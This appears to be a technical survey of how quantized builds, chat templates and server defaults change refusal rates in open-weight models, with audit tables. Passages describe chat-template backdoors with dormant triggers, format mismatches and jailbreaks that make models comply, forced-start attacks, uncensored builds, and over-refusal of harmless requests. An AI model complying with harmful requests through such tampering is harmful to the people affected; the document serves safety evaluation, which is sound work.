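# Safety Defaults in Quantizers, Inference Servers and Fine-Tuning Wrappers for Open Models

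## From released weights to a running model

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Before release, the developer usually trains the model to decline harmful requests and to follow a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The developer then tests how well this training worked. Those tests apply to the original, which is the model as released, normally with 16 bits per weight. Many users instead run a build, a copy converted by a particular tool with particular settings, on server software that the developer did not write. Each tool also has defaults, which are what it does when the user sets nothing. The build, the server software and the defaults all affect whether the developer's safety test results still hold for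 the replies a user sees.

### One release, two machines

Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, released Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, as a repository on Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models. The repository holds the weights at two bytes each, about 54 gigabytes in total, along with a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the units the model reads), a chat template, recommended settings and a page of documentation called a model card.

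Few laptops can hold 54 gigabytes in memory, so someone, usually with no tie to the developer, converts the model to a smaller form. The converter uses llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware. A script first packs the weights, tokenizer data and template into one file in the GGUF format. A second program then quantizes the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. A simple 4-bit scheme divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole-number code for each weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 gets the code 7 and is read back as 0.14. The 27 billion weights now take up about 16 or 17 gigabytes, and the laptop's owner can download and run them with Ollama or LM Studio, two popular programs that use llama.cpp.

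The converter makes choices that the file's name doesn't show. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists what goes into a build besides the weights: a recipe that sets how many bits each part of the model gets, calibration statistics from running the model over sample text, the tokenizer and template, and the compiler and processor used. The label "Q4_K_M", which marks a very common kind of 4-bit build, specifies only some of these. Liu and Tsai examined four repositories whose publisher had shared the source files and named the software release, and they could not recreate any of the Q4_K_M files from the information in the model card alone.

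Sometimes the same team fine-tunes, quantizes and distributes a model. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) documents a fine-tuned version of InternLM2.5-7B that its makers converted to Q4_K_M and uploaded themselves. The report says the conversion can be done with llama.cpp's script or online with gguf-my-repo, a page on Hugging Face. It puts the storage saving at about 70%, with over 90% of task performance kept, but refusal rate would have to be measured separately.

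A company with its own graphics processors can instead load the original model at full precision into vLLM, an open-source server built to answer many users at once. A fine-tuner may first have trained the model further, perhaps on the company's documents. Training a LoRA adapter takes less memory and computation than retraining all the weights. The original weights stay frozen, and the fine-tuner trains two thin matrices whose product the server adds to a frozen weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

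The company may instead have picked a merged model, which is made without further training by combining the weights of two or more existing models arithmetically. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. The merged model takes something from each parent model, including any changes the parent's publisher made to its refusals.

A running server stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. With long conversations and many users, this cache can take up more memory than the weights, so servers offer the option of storing it at lower precision too. This rounds the vectors stored for the conversation, including those for the system prompt, but does not change the weights.

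Three more parties affect how the model behaves without editing its weights. The hub decides which files to scan, display or take down. The maintainers of the server software set the defaults for which template applies, how the server picks each token and how much of a conversation it keeps. The application builder writes the system prompt and decides whether to add other checks on inputs and outputs.

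### Where the safety behaviour sits

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored mostly in its weights. During safety training, the developer adjusts the weights until the most probable response to a harmful request begins with a refusal. No separate part of the file holds this behaviour, so inspecting the file after conversion cannot confirm that the model still refuses. Someone has to send harmful requests to the converted model and read the replies.

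The habit also depends on how the prompt is formatted. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, and only the markers in that sequence separate the system prompt from the user's question. The chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into that sequence, with the markers that the model saw in training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that wrong markers degrade replies or break generation. It also cites earlier research, ChatBug, in which a mismatch between the training format and the format in use led models to comply with requests that they would otherwise refuse. A template can also insert a default system prompt when the application supplies none.

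Generation settings also affect whether a model refuses. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the settings determine how the server chooses among them. Suppose that after a harmful request, the first token of a refusal has a probability of 95% and the first token of a compliant answer has 5%. A server that always picks the most likely token will start a refusal every time. With the same weights and prompt, a server at temperature 1, which samples in proportion to the probabilities, will start to comply in about one reply in twenty.

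Filters run outside the model, so they can still work when the model no longer refuses harmful requests. A common kind is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe and leaves the application to act on the label.

These parts do not travel equally well:

| Part | What a GGUF converter does with it | Who has to set it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained weights | Copies them, usually with rounding | Nobody can, short of making a new build |
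| Chat template, with any default system prompt | Normally copies it into the file | The user or server operator, if the copy is missing or wrong or the server uses its own |
| The application's system prompt | Nothing; it was never in the release | The application builder |
| Generation settings | Varies with the converter's version | The user or server operator, unless the tool reads the developer's values |
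| Filters | Nothing; they are separate software | The application builder |

A developer who also offers the model on its own website can run all of these parts there. If the website refuses a request that a local build answers, the user is comparing two whole systems. The website's refusal may come from a filter or a system prompt that was never in the download, so the difference is weak evidence that the conversion damaged the model.

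### Counting refusals

To tell whether a conversion did damage, experimenters usually measure the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. They need a second number beside it for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because its wording resembles a harmful one. "How do I kill a Python process?" is the sort of question that sets it off. Imagine a tester who puts 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless but alarming-sounding ones to an original and to three builds of it:

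| Model | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined | All requests declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Build A | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Build B | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Build C | 60 | 35 | 95 |

Build A's refusal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, and people who ask it for something dangerous now get it far more often. Build B refuses truly dangerous requests as often as the original, but it also turns away a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal. Build C has both faults. A tester who pooled the 200 requests would count 95 refusals for Build C, the same as for the original, and conclude that nothing had changed.

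With 100 requests and a rate near 90%, the standard error is about three points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100), so a build that scores 88% may be no worse than its original.

Measuring refusals also requires a judge to decide what counts as one. The judge may be a list of phrases, another language model or a person. If it misses one refusal in ten, a true refusal rate of 90% is measured as 81%. The comparison between the original model and the build is still valid if the judge makes the same mistake on both, but not if the build words its refusals differently.

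Broken builds are especially likely to mislead judges. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested files that streamed text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing, but solved almost none of the programming tasks. A judge that only searches for "I cannot" would probably record such a build as complying with every request.

### Who makes the builds that people run

Hugging Face held over three million public models by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's own figures. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues count over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on the hub, and they estimate that GGUF accounts for 89.5% of its quantized models. The files contain 3,130 distinct chat templates, or roughly one for every 57 repositories, which suggests that converters mostly copy templates. A mistake in a widely copied template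 can reach many builds.

The developers make very few of these files. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on the hub, or about 0.2%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report the hub issued in August. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 builds of Qwen3.6-27B from seven uploaders, including 26 from bartowski, 23 from mradermacher and 21 from Unsloth, but none from Qwen. Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivative models on the hub, according to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

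Download figures also suggest that many people use repackaged models, which the number of files alone does not establish. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%. For a single family of merged models, *Darwin Family* (2026) lists about 33,000 downloads of the official files by April 2026, compared with about 45,700 of bartowski's builds and 17,900 from other converters, so about two-thirds of the downloads came from third parties.

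Downloads are a rough proxy for use because automated systems fetch some files repeatedly, and one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a whole firm. Still, the direction is hard to dispute, and Hugging Face (2026) drew the same conclusion in its spring report, writing that such intermediaries "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

The 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined in August 2026 came from only 61 publishers. Nineteen of the model cards listed the llama.cpp release used for the build, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard text. None of the repositories fully recorded the build environment (the compiler, its settings and the processor) in either the file or the model card. A few dozen accounts therefore decide, with little documentation, how to round the most popular open models and which template to include with them.

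The desktop programs at the end of the chain are also used to run public services, so their defaults can affect strangers. Patodiya cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted model services, 155,423 of them running Ollama.

### Accident, removal and tampering

A build may refuse less than its original because of a change nobody noticed, because someone wanted it to, or because someone meant to deceive.

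Accidental loss is a change that no one intended. Patodiya documents a clear case involving programming ability rather than refusals. She ran 305 builds from the official Ollama library through a short coding test and found seven that solved at most six of the 164 tasks in the full set. She then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights. Every tensor (a block of the model's numbers) matched the library's files exactly, so the files were intact and the conversion had worked as designed, even though the resulting models failed nearly every task. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding calibration data raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the compression levels that had failed.

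Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded a functional test. Even a test like Patodiya's catches only gross failure, so a build that refused a third fewer requests but still wrote good code would pass.

Deliberate removal is when a user or publisher openly strips a model's refusals. In June 2026, a model listing on Hugging Face showed a file named "gemma-4-12B-it-uncensored-heretic-GGUF" alongside ordinary conversions. People who download a file with that name know that its refusals have been removed. Such builds matter to the debate over whether to release weights at all, but they provide little evidence about whether the conversion tools are reliable.

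Tampering occurs when a distributor alters a build and passes it off as an ordinary copy. Fogel and colleagues showed that a distributor can do this by changing the chat template and leaving the weights unchanged.

The distinction matters because a check that finds one problem can miss another. Testing a build with harmful requests will expose accidental loss, since the fault shows up on ordinary prompts, but it can miss an alteration that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. Rebuilding the file and comparing the numbers will expose altered weights, but Patodiya's five broken files passed that comparison. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because Liu and Tsai found that honest conversions of the same model on two kinds of processor can differ in their bytes. Without a record of the build environment, an outsider cannot tell whether a difference came from tampering.

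People can also unintentionally end up using a model whose safeguards someone else removed on purpose. This happens when someone averages an openly uncensored model with an ordinary one and gives the result a neutral name.

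## Weight quantization and what audits found about refusal

Quantization slightly alters almost every weight in a model, and nearly every build that fits on a laptop has been quantized. Few people repeat the safety tests afterwards. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a developer evaluates the model at full precision and the results are assumed to apply to the compressed build. Several research teams have now checked whether they do, mostly on models with fewer than ten billion weights. In 4-bit builds, they found anything from almost no change in refusals to a fall of 68 percentage points.

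### Rounding with a shared scale

A quantizer rounds each weight to a whole-number multiple of a step, the scale that its group of weights shares, and stores the multiple as a code. Four bits allow 16 codes, for instance from −8 to 7. Take a group of four weights, 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04. To give the largest weight the code 7, the step has to be 0.70 / 7 = 0.10:

| Original weight | Code | Weight read back | Error |
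| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The errors stay within half a step, here 0.05, but a single large weight can increase the step for the whole group. If the group also held a weight of 2.10, the step would be 0.30, and the same four weights would be reconstructed as 0.60, 0.00, −0.30 and 0.00. Smaller groups limit this effect but take more storage. A 16-bit scale for each group adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128, and half a bit in groups of 32.

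A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds the products, so the effect of an error in a weight depends on the input it multiplies. If all four inputs are 1, the original group contributes 0.53 and the rounded group 0.50. If the fourth input is 10 instead, the contributions are 0.89 and 0.50, because rounding removed the small weight that multiplies that input.

### What GPTQ, AWQ and k-quants do differently

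GPTQ rounds the weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. It needs calibration text, which the person making the build runs through the original model. For each layer, GPTQ tries to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original weight matrix, Ŵ is the rounded one and X is the layer's inputs from the calibration text. It rounds the weights in sequence and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error.

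Suppose two weights of 0.14 and 0.34 always receive the same input. Plain rounding with a step of 0.10 gives 0.10 and 0.30, so their sum falls from 0.48 to 0.40. GPTQ rounds 0.14 down to 0.10, adds the missing 0.04 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.38 up to 0.40. The sum is then 0.50, an error of 0.02 instead of 0.08.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights that are multiplied by large inputs. It measures the average input size in each channel on calibration text, multiplies the weights in the channels with large inputs by a factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor so that the product is unchanged. In the group above, AWQ might double the fourth weight to 0.08 and halve its input to 5. The weight now rounds to 0.10 and contributes 0.50, compared with 0.40 before quantization and 0 with plain rounding. AWQ searches for the factors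 that give the smallest output error on the calibration text.

The quantizer for k-quants, llama.cpp's main family of formats, works mostly from the model's weights. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, each block of 32 weights has its own scale and minimum, and every eight blocks share two 16-bit numbers used to reconstruct those scales and minimums. This comes to 4.5 bits per weight. The quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest weighted rounding error. The "M" in Q4_K_M stands for a medium mix, in which some of the more sensitive matrices get about 6.6 bits per weight. If a user supplies an importance matrix, a file of average squared inputs from calibration text, the quantizer counts errors more heavily in channels with large inputs.

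Defaults for calibration text differ from tool to tool:

- AutoAWQ, a widely used program for making AWQ builds, takes 128 samples from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and uses groups of 128 weights.
- The GPTQ option in Hugging Face's Transformers library requires the user to choose a dataset. It offers web pages from C4 and Wikipedia articles from WikiText by name.
- llama.cpp uses no calibration text for its common k-quants unless the user adds an importance matrix.
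- bitsandbytes, the library behind the 4-bit loading option in Transformers, needs no calibration. It uses a format called FP4 unless the user selects NF4, whose 16 levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

None of these procedures gives refusals special importance. Calibration text from web pages and encyclopedia articles contains few exchanges in which an assistant declines a request, so an error that matters mainly in such exchanges adds little to the total error that GPTQ and AWQ try to minimize. Calibration text is therefore a plausible cause of lost refusals, but there is little evidence of its influence. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger replaced generic calibration text with mathematics and science questions. Reasoning scores rose by as much as half in models from which they had deleted weights, but did not rise significantly in quantized models. The researchers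 did not repeat the test with refusals.

### Kadadekar's audit of 51 model-format pairs

The most alarming figures come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tests the common assumption that a new build still refuses if its answers are still good. The audit covers six models from four families: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Kadadekar tested seven GGUF precision levels, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Including baselines, the matrix has 51 rows, each pairing one model with one format.

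Kadadekar ran the model in each row on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality measures compared answers with reference texts. One of these measures, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. The safety prompts included plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with wording meant to prevent a refusal. Kadadekar compared each build with the 16-bit original or, if that was unavailable, with the most precise build of the same model.

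A row counts as "hidden-danger" when quality falls by no more than 2 points, or improves, while the refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage points. A near case allows a quality loss of up to 5 points. Nine rows met the main definition and one was a near case:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
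| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. It omits those of Qwen2.5-1.5B only because their quality collapsed along with their refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. By elimination, Qwen2.5-7B was the only model whose AWQ and GPTQ builds passed Kadadekar's checks.

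The GGUF builds did much better. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in the Q5_K_M builds. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, a project report with the same 51-row matrix, gives a maximum of 3.2 points when phrase matching replaces the judge. At Q4_K_M, the largest change under the judge was also 2.7 points, though Kadadekar's wider checks rejected one of the six builds. At Q2_K, which has roughly half as many bits per weight, the largest change was 16.4 points and three of the six builds failed. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as a cautious floor for review but still recommends testing each build directly.

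No quality measure could replace the safety tests. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the association was positive in some models and negative in others. Von Rad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different models and benchmarks. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, they found almost no rank correlation (−0.04) between retained performance and retained safety.

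Some individual rows are less certain than the overall pattern. All ten refusal changes are whole multiples of 1/220, so each build was probably tested on 220 prompts, which would make a 12-point loss about 26 prompts. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. The table's refusal figures appear to come from phrase matching, while the paper's summary by format uses the model judge. In that summary, the largest change at Q3_K_S is 8.2 points, below the 10-point threshold that the Llama-3.2-1B build crosses in the table. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, found 89.9% agreement with Gemma, and reports that none of the ten rows changed category. However, both judges are language models, and no person checked their labels.

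Microsoft released Phi-2 without training it on human feedback, so its refusals did not come from the safety training that later models receive. Its 55-point loss is therefore weak evidence about models with that training.

The audit's scope is also narrow. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) covers models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. The prompts were in English, and each conversation had a single turn, so the results do not cover a user who keeps pressing after a refusal.

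### Methods that train the model while rounding it

Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared more methods, testing 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. They wrote one of the benchmarks, a set of 1,067 difficult questions, and published 4,268 answers that human annotators had labeled for safety. Four of the six methods round a finished model, while the other two train it during or after rounding and generally produced less safe models. No method was best across all models, benchmarks and bit widths. AWQ was among the stronger methods at 4 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses in Kadadekar's AWQ builds.

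Quantization-aware training runs the model with rounded weights while it learns, so that it can adapt to them. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave the training algorithm without a usable gradient. The straight-through estimator solves this by computing the output with the rounded weights and then computing the update as if no rounding had taken place. QLoRA instead freezes the weights at 4 bits and trains a LoRA adapter in higher precision on top of them.

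Both methods therefore expose the model to new training data, and the data may do more harm than the rounding. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, connect the poor results to earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals even at full precision. *Q-resafe* (2025) likewise warns that the datasets people use during quantization can introduce safety risks. But rounding may make the problem worse. According to *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, quantized models lose their safety training during fine-tuning much more easily than full-precision models do, because the rounding error shifts the starting point of training and then distorts its path. To measure how much of the damage in a QLoRA model comes from the 4-bit weights, an experimenter has to fine-tune the full-precision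 model on the same data and compare the two.

### Korean, Arabic and the choice of eight bits or four

An English-only audit can miss much of the damage. Al Hakim and colleagues gave harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite classify the replies. The first column of figures gives the share of safe replies from the original, and the others give the change in percentage points:

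| Model and language | Original (%) | GPTQ | AWQ | FP8 | LLM.int8() |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | −1.4 | −1.2 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | −4.6 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | −8.4 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | −16.5 | −7.2 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
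| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | −6.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | −9.1 | −3.8 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

Averaged over the three models, GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies by about 1 point in English, 7 in Korean and 9 in Arabic. AWQ lowered it by less than half a point in English and about 4 points in both Korean and Arabic. Only 15.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's Korean replies were safe before quantization, and that share fell by more than half, to 6.9%.

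A lost safe reply can be replaced by irrelevant or nonsensical text, which the classifier counted separately from harmful replies. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B seems to have had wider problems, since its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, made Gemma-7B produce invalid or irrelevant text, which the automatic classifiers on two other benchmarks scored as a 100% success rate for harmful requests. Al Hakim and colleagues left that build out of their later analysis.

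The study concludes that dynamic methods are more stable than static ones. Static methods fix their settings in advance using calibration text, while dynamic methods compute the scale for a layer's inputs as the model runs. However, both dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits, while the static methods GPTQ and AWQ store weights at 4. SmoothQuant, a static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the two dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen. The number of bits therefore explains the difference in stability at least as well as the static/dynamic distinction does.

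### Four results for one small model

The sharpest disagreement between audits concerns Llama-3.2-1B. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested it with all 520 AdvBench requests, and Kadadekar's safety prompts also drew on that collection. All four builds below store most weights at about 4 bits:

| Audit | Format | Change in refusal rate (points) |
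| --- | --- | --- |
| Kadadekar | GPTQ | −68.2 |
| Kadadekar | AWQ | −61.8 |
| Kadadekar | Q4_K_M | At most 2.7 either way, by model judge |
| Abbas and colleagues | NF4 | −0.4 |

Rounding to 4 bits does not by itself destroy this model's refusals. GPTQ and AWQ may be worse for refusals than the other formats. In Von Rad and colleagues' tests, GPTQ did cause losses on larger models. With the original model's safety score set to 100, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B scored 84 and that of Qwen2.5-7B scored 87, while the AWQ builds scored 98 and 93. The score also rises when a model answers harmless requests, so it reflects over-refusal as well as refusal of harmful requests. Still, these losses are far smaller than those in Kadadekar's small models, and AWQ did fairly well.

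The software may account for part of the difference. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama and made the others with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. If a baseline and a 4-bit build ran in different programs that formatted the prompt differently, some of the loss would come from the formatting. There is some reason to suspect this because both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B gained more than eight points in BERTScore, which is odd for a procedure that only adds error. Running the 16-bit model with the same program and prompt format as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would show whether the software contributed.

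Audits have also found changes in both directions. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B both refused over 20 points less. But *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that a 4-bit build of the same model complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, while a 4-bit build of another model complied with more. The direction can vary with the number of bits. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, refused 18.5 points less at 4 bits and 10.2 points more at 8 bits.

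Abbas and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion weights. At 4 bits, refusals fell significantly in four of them and rose significantly in none. Prasad and Pal (2026), who also varied the sampling temperature, found 4-bit quantization close to neutral for most models. Both results are consistent with large losses in particular builds, because the average change across models can be small even when one model loses a fifth of its refusals.

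### Borderline requests and unreliable judges

Small rounding errors matter most when a model is close to undecided. One can describe its leaning with a margin, the difference between the scores it gives to refusing and to complying. A positive margin means that it refuses. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them*, propose a simple rule for how the margin changes, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives as

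m′ ≈ c·m + b,

where m is the original's margin and m′ the build's. The factor c is usually below one, so margins shrink, and b moves them all in one direction. Wu and colleagues report that the rule predicts how often decisions flip in 16 language models. Suppose c is 0.9 and b is −0.4. A request with a margin of 3 still gets a refusal, because its new margin is 2.3. A request with a margin of 0.3 ends up at −0.13, and the model complies. If b were +0.4 instead, the build would refuse some requests that the original answered.

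The rule could explain how audits can disagree and all be correct. A test set of blatant requests, which have large margins, will show almost no change. The same build can show a large change on requests that are disguised, ambiguous or in a language in which the model refuses less reliably. *Sirius-Tiamat* offers some support from a small model built to make decisions in a single pass. On familiar data, 4% of its decisions had a margin below one, compared with 59% on public test sets, and the same quantization flipped more decisions on the public sets. The fitted rule predicted the share of flips to within 1.3 points at every bit width. But c was about 1.0 even at 4 bits, so the margins moved without shrinking, and neither study shows that the rule holds for refusals.

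Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score pairs of answers, found that 4-bit rounding reversed about 4% of one model's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points. The same happens with refusals. For Gemma-3-1B, Abbas and colleagues measured a net fall of 6.2 points in the refusal rate, but nearly 18% of the harmful requests changed outcome. An audit that reports only the refusal rates before and after quantization would miss most of those changes.

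The effect of quantization also depends on the type of attack. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier research in which quantized models resisted transferred attacks better than the originals but were more vulnerable to direct ones. Attackers tune transferred attacks on another model, often character by character, and rounding the target model's weights may disturb whatever made them work. An audit that relies on transferred attacks could therefore find that quantization improves safety.

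Finally, the judge can create a difference that isn't there. Abbas and colleagues write the measured refusal rate as

measured rate = s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π),

where π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the judge recognises and c the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else (a different c from the one in Wu's rule). As long as s and c stay the same and the judge does better than chance, its errors can shrink a real change but cannot reverse it. But suppose the build words its refusals differently. Both models refuse 80% of requests and the judge never mistakes compliance for refusal, but it recognises 95% of the original's refusals and only 85% of the build's. The measured rates are 76% and 68%, and a model that has not changed seems to have lost 8 points.

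Abbas and colleagues found mistakes of this sort in an ordinary phrase detector. One family of models used a curly apostrophe in its refusals, which was missing from the detector's list. Other refusals came after a long preamble, beyond the 200 characters that the detector checked. After correcting both faults, they found that refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. Harmful compliance, which they estimated with the help of human labels, rose by only 2.6 points. The figures differ partly because a tiny model that fails to refuse may just ramble, which lowers the refusal rate without adding harmful compliance. The human labels also have weaknesses, since two people labelled only 100 replies and often disagreed before settling on a common label.

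None of these judge errors is large enough to explain the 57-point change that Kadadekar measured with a model judge for one AWQ build. But most 4-bit results are changes of three or four points, and at that size the choice of judge can determine whether a paper reports a loss.

### Model size and official 4-bit releases

Larger models probably tolerate weight quantization better, but the evidence about refusals is mixed. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates by over 60 points in the 1-billion-weight Llama model, just over 20 in the 3-billion one and between 12 and 16 in Mistral-7B. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues also found larger models behaved more consistently across methods. Abbas and colleagues saw the reverse within the SmolLM2 family, where the 4-bit loss grew from 4.0 points at 135 million weights to 9.8 at 360 million and 18.5 at 1.7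 billion. Very small models may lose less because they refuse little even before quantization.

Evidence on models above 30 billion weights is mostly indirect. Von Rad and colleagues compressed models of up to 70 billion weights and found that the larger ones generally kept more of their ability, but they measured safety only on models of 7 to 8 billion. Chang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, studied models of 7 to 70 billion weights at 3 and 4 bits. The errors of different quantization methods on ordinary web text had an average correlation of 0.82, so the methods tend to do badly on the same passages. The choice of model would matter more than the choice of method if refusals followed the same pattern, but results on web text can't establish that they do. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, tested refusals in models of up to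 72 billion weights, but quantized the KV cache rather than the weights.

An official 4-bit release avoids much of the problem. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale. It did the final training and the evaluations in that format, so its safety results apply to the weights that users download. Converting those weights to another 4-bit format rounds them a second time, so the resulting build needs its own test.

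## Why two 4-bit builds differ, and how to test one

Two explanations could account for the conflicting audits. Refusal may be fragile enough that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding disturbs it. Whether a model then refuses more or less would depend on the model, and the choice of quantizer would hardly matter. Alternatively, the effect may depend on the particular errors a quantizer makes, in which case two builds of one model at the same number of bits could differ, with one refusing more than the original model and the other less.

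It is reasonable to suspect that refusals are fragile under quantization. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, so a small disturbance there can change the rest of the reply. Theoretical work also tends to treat rounding as random noise, as *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) does for a different kind of quantization.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), Ege Kaya tested the two explanations against each other. Kaya damaged models with errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding but arranged differently, then checked whether refusals changed in the same way.

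### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya used three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and made the main builds with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers that by default uses plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights. In the forced-start test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed, so every build of that model continued the same words. In the free-start test, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. A larger language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

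The table shows the percentage-point change from the original to the 4-bit build. The last column covers 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful compliance, forced start | Compliance with jailbreaks, free start | Refusal of harmless look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

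Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply already begun more often, on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The increase was much larger under human labels, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Forcing the start of a reply is more a probe than a realistic attack, since anyone who holds the weights has easier ways to remove refusals. But the same build also complied slightly more often without a forced start, on 4.3% of requests instead of 1.6%.

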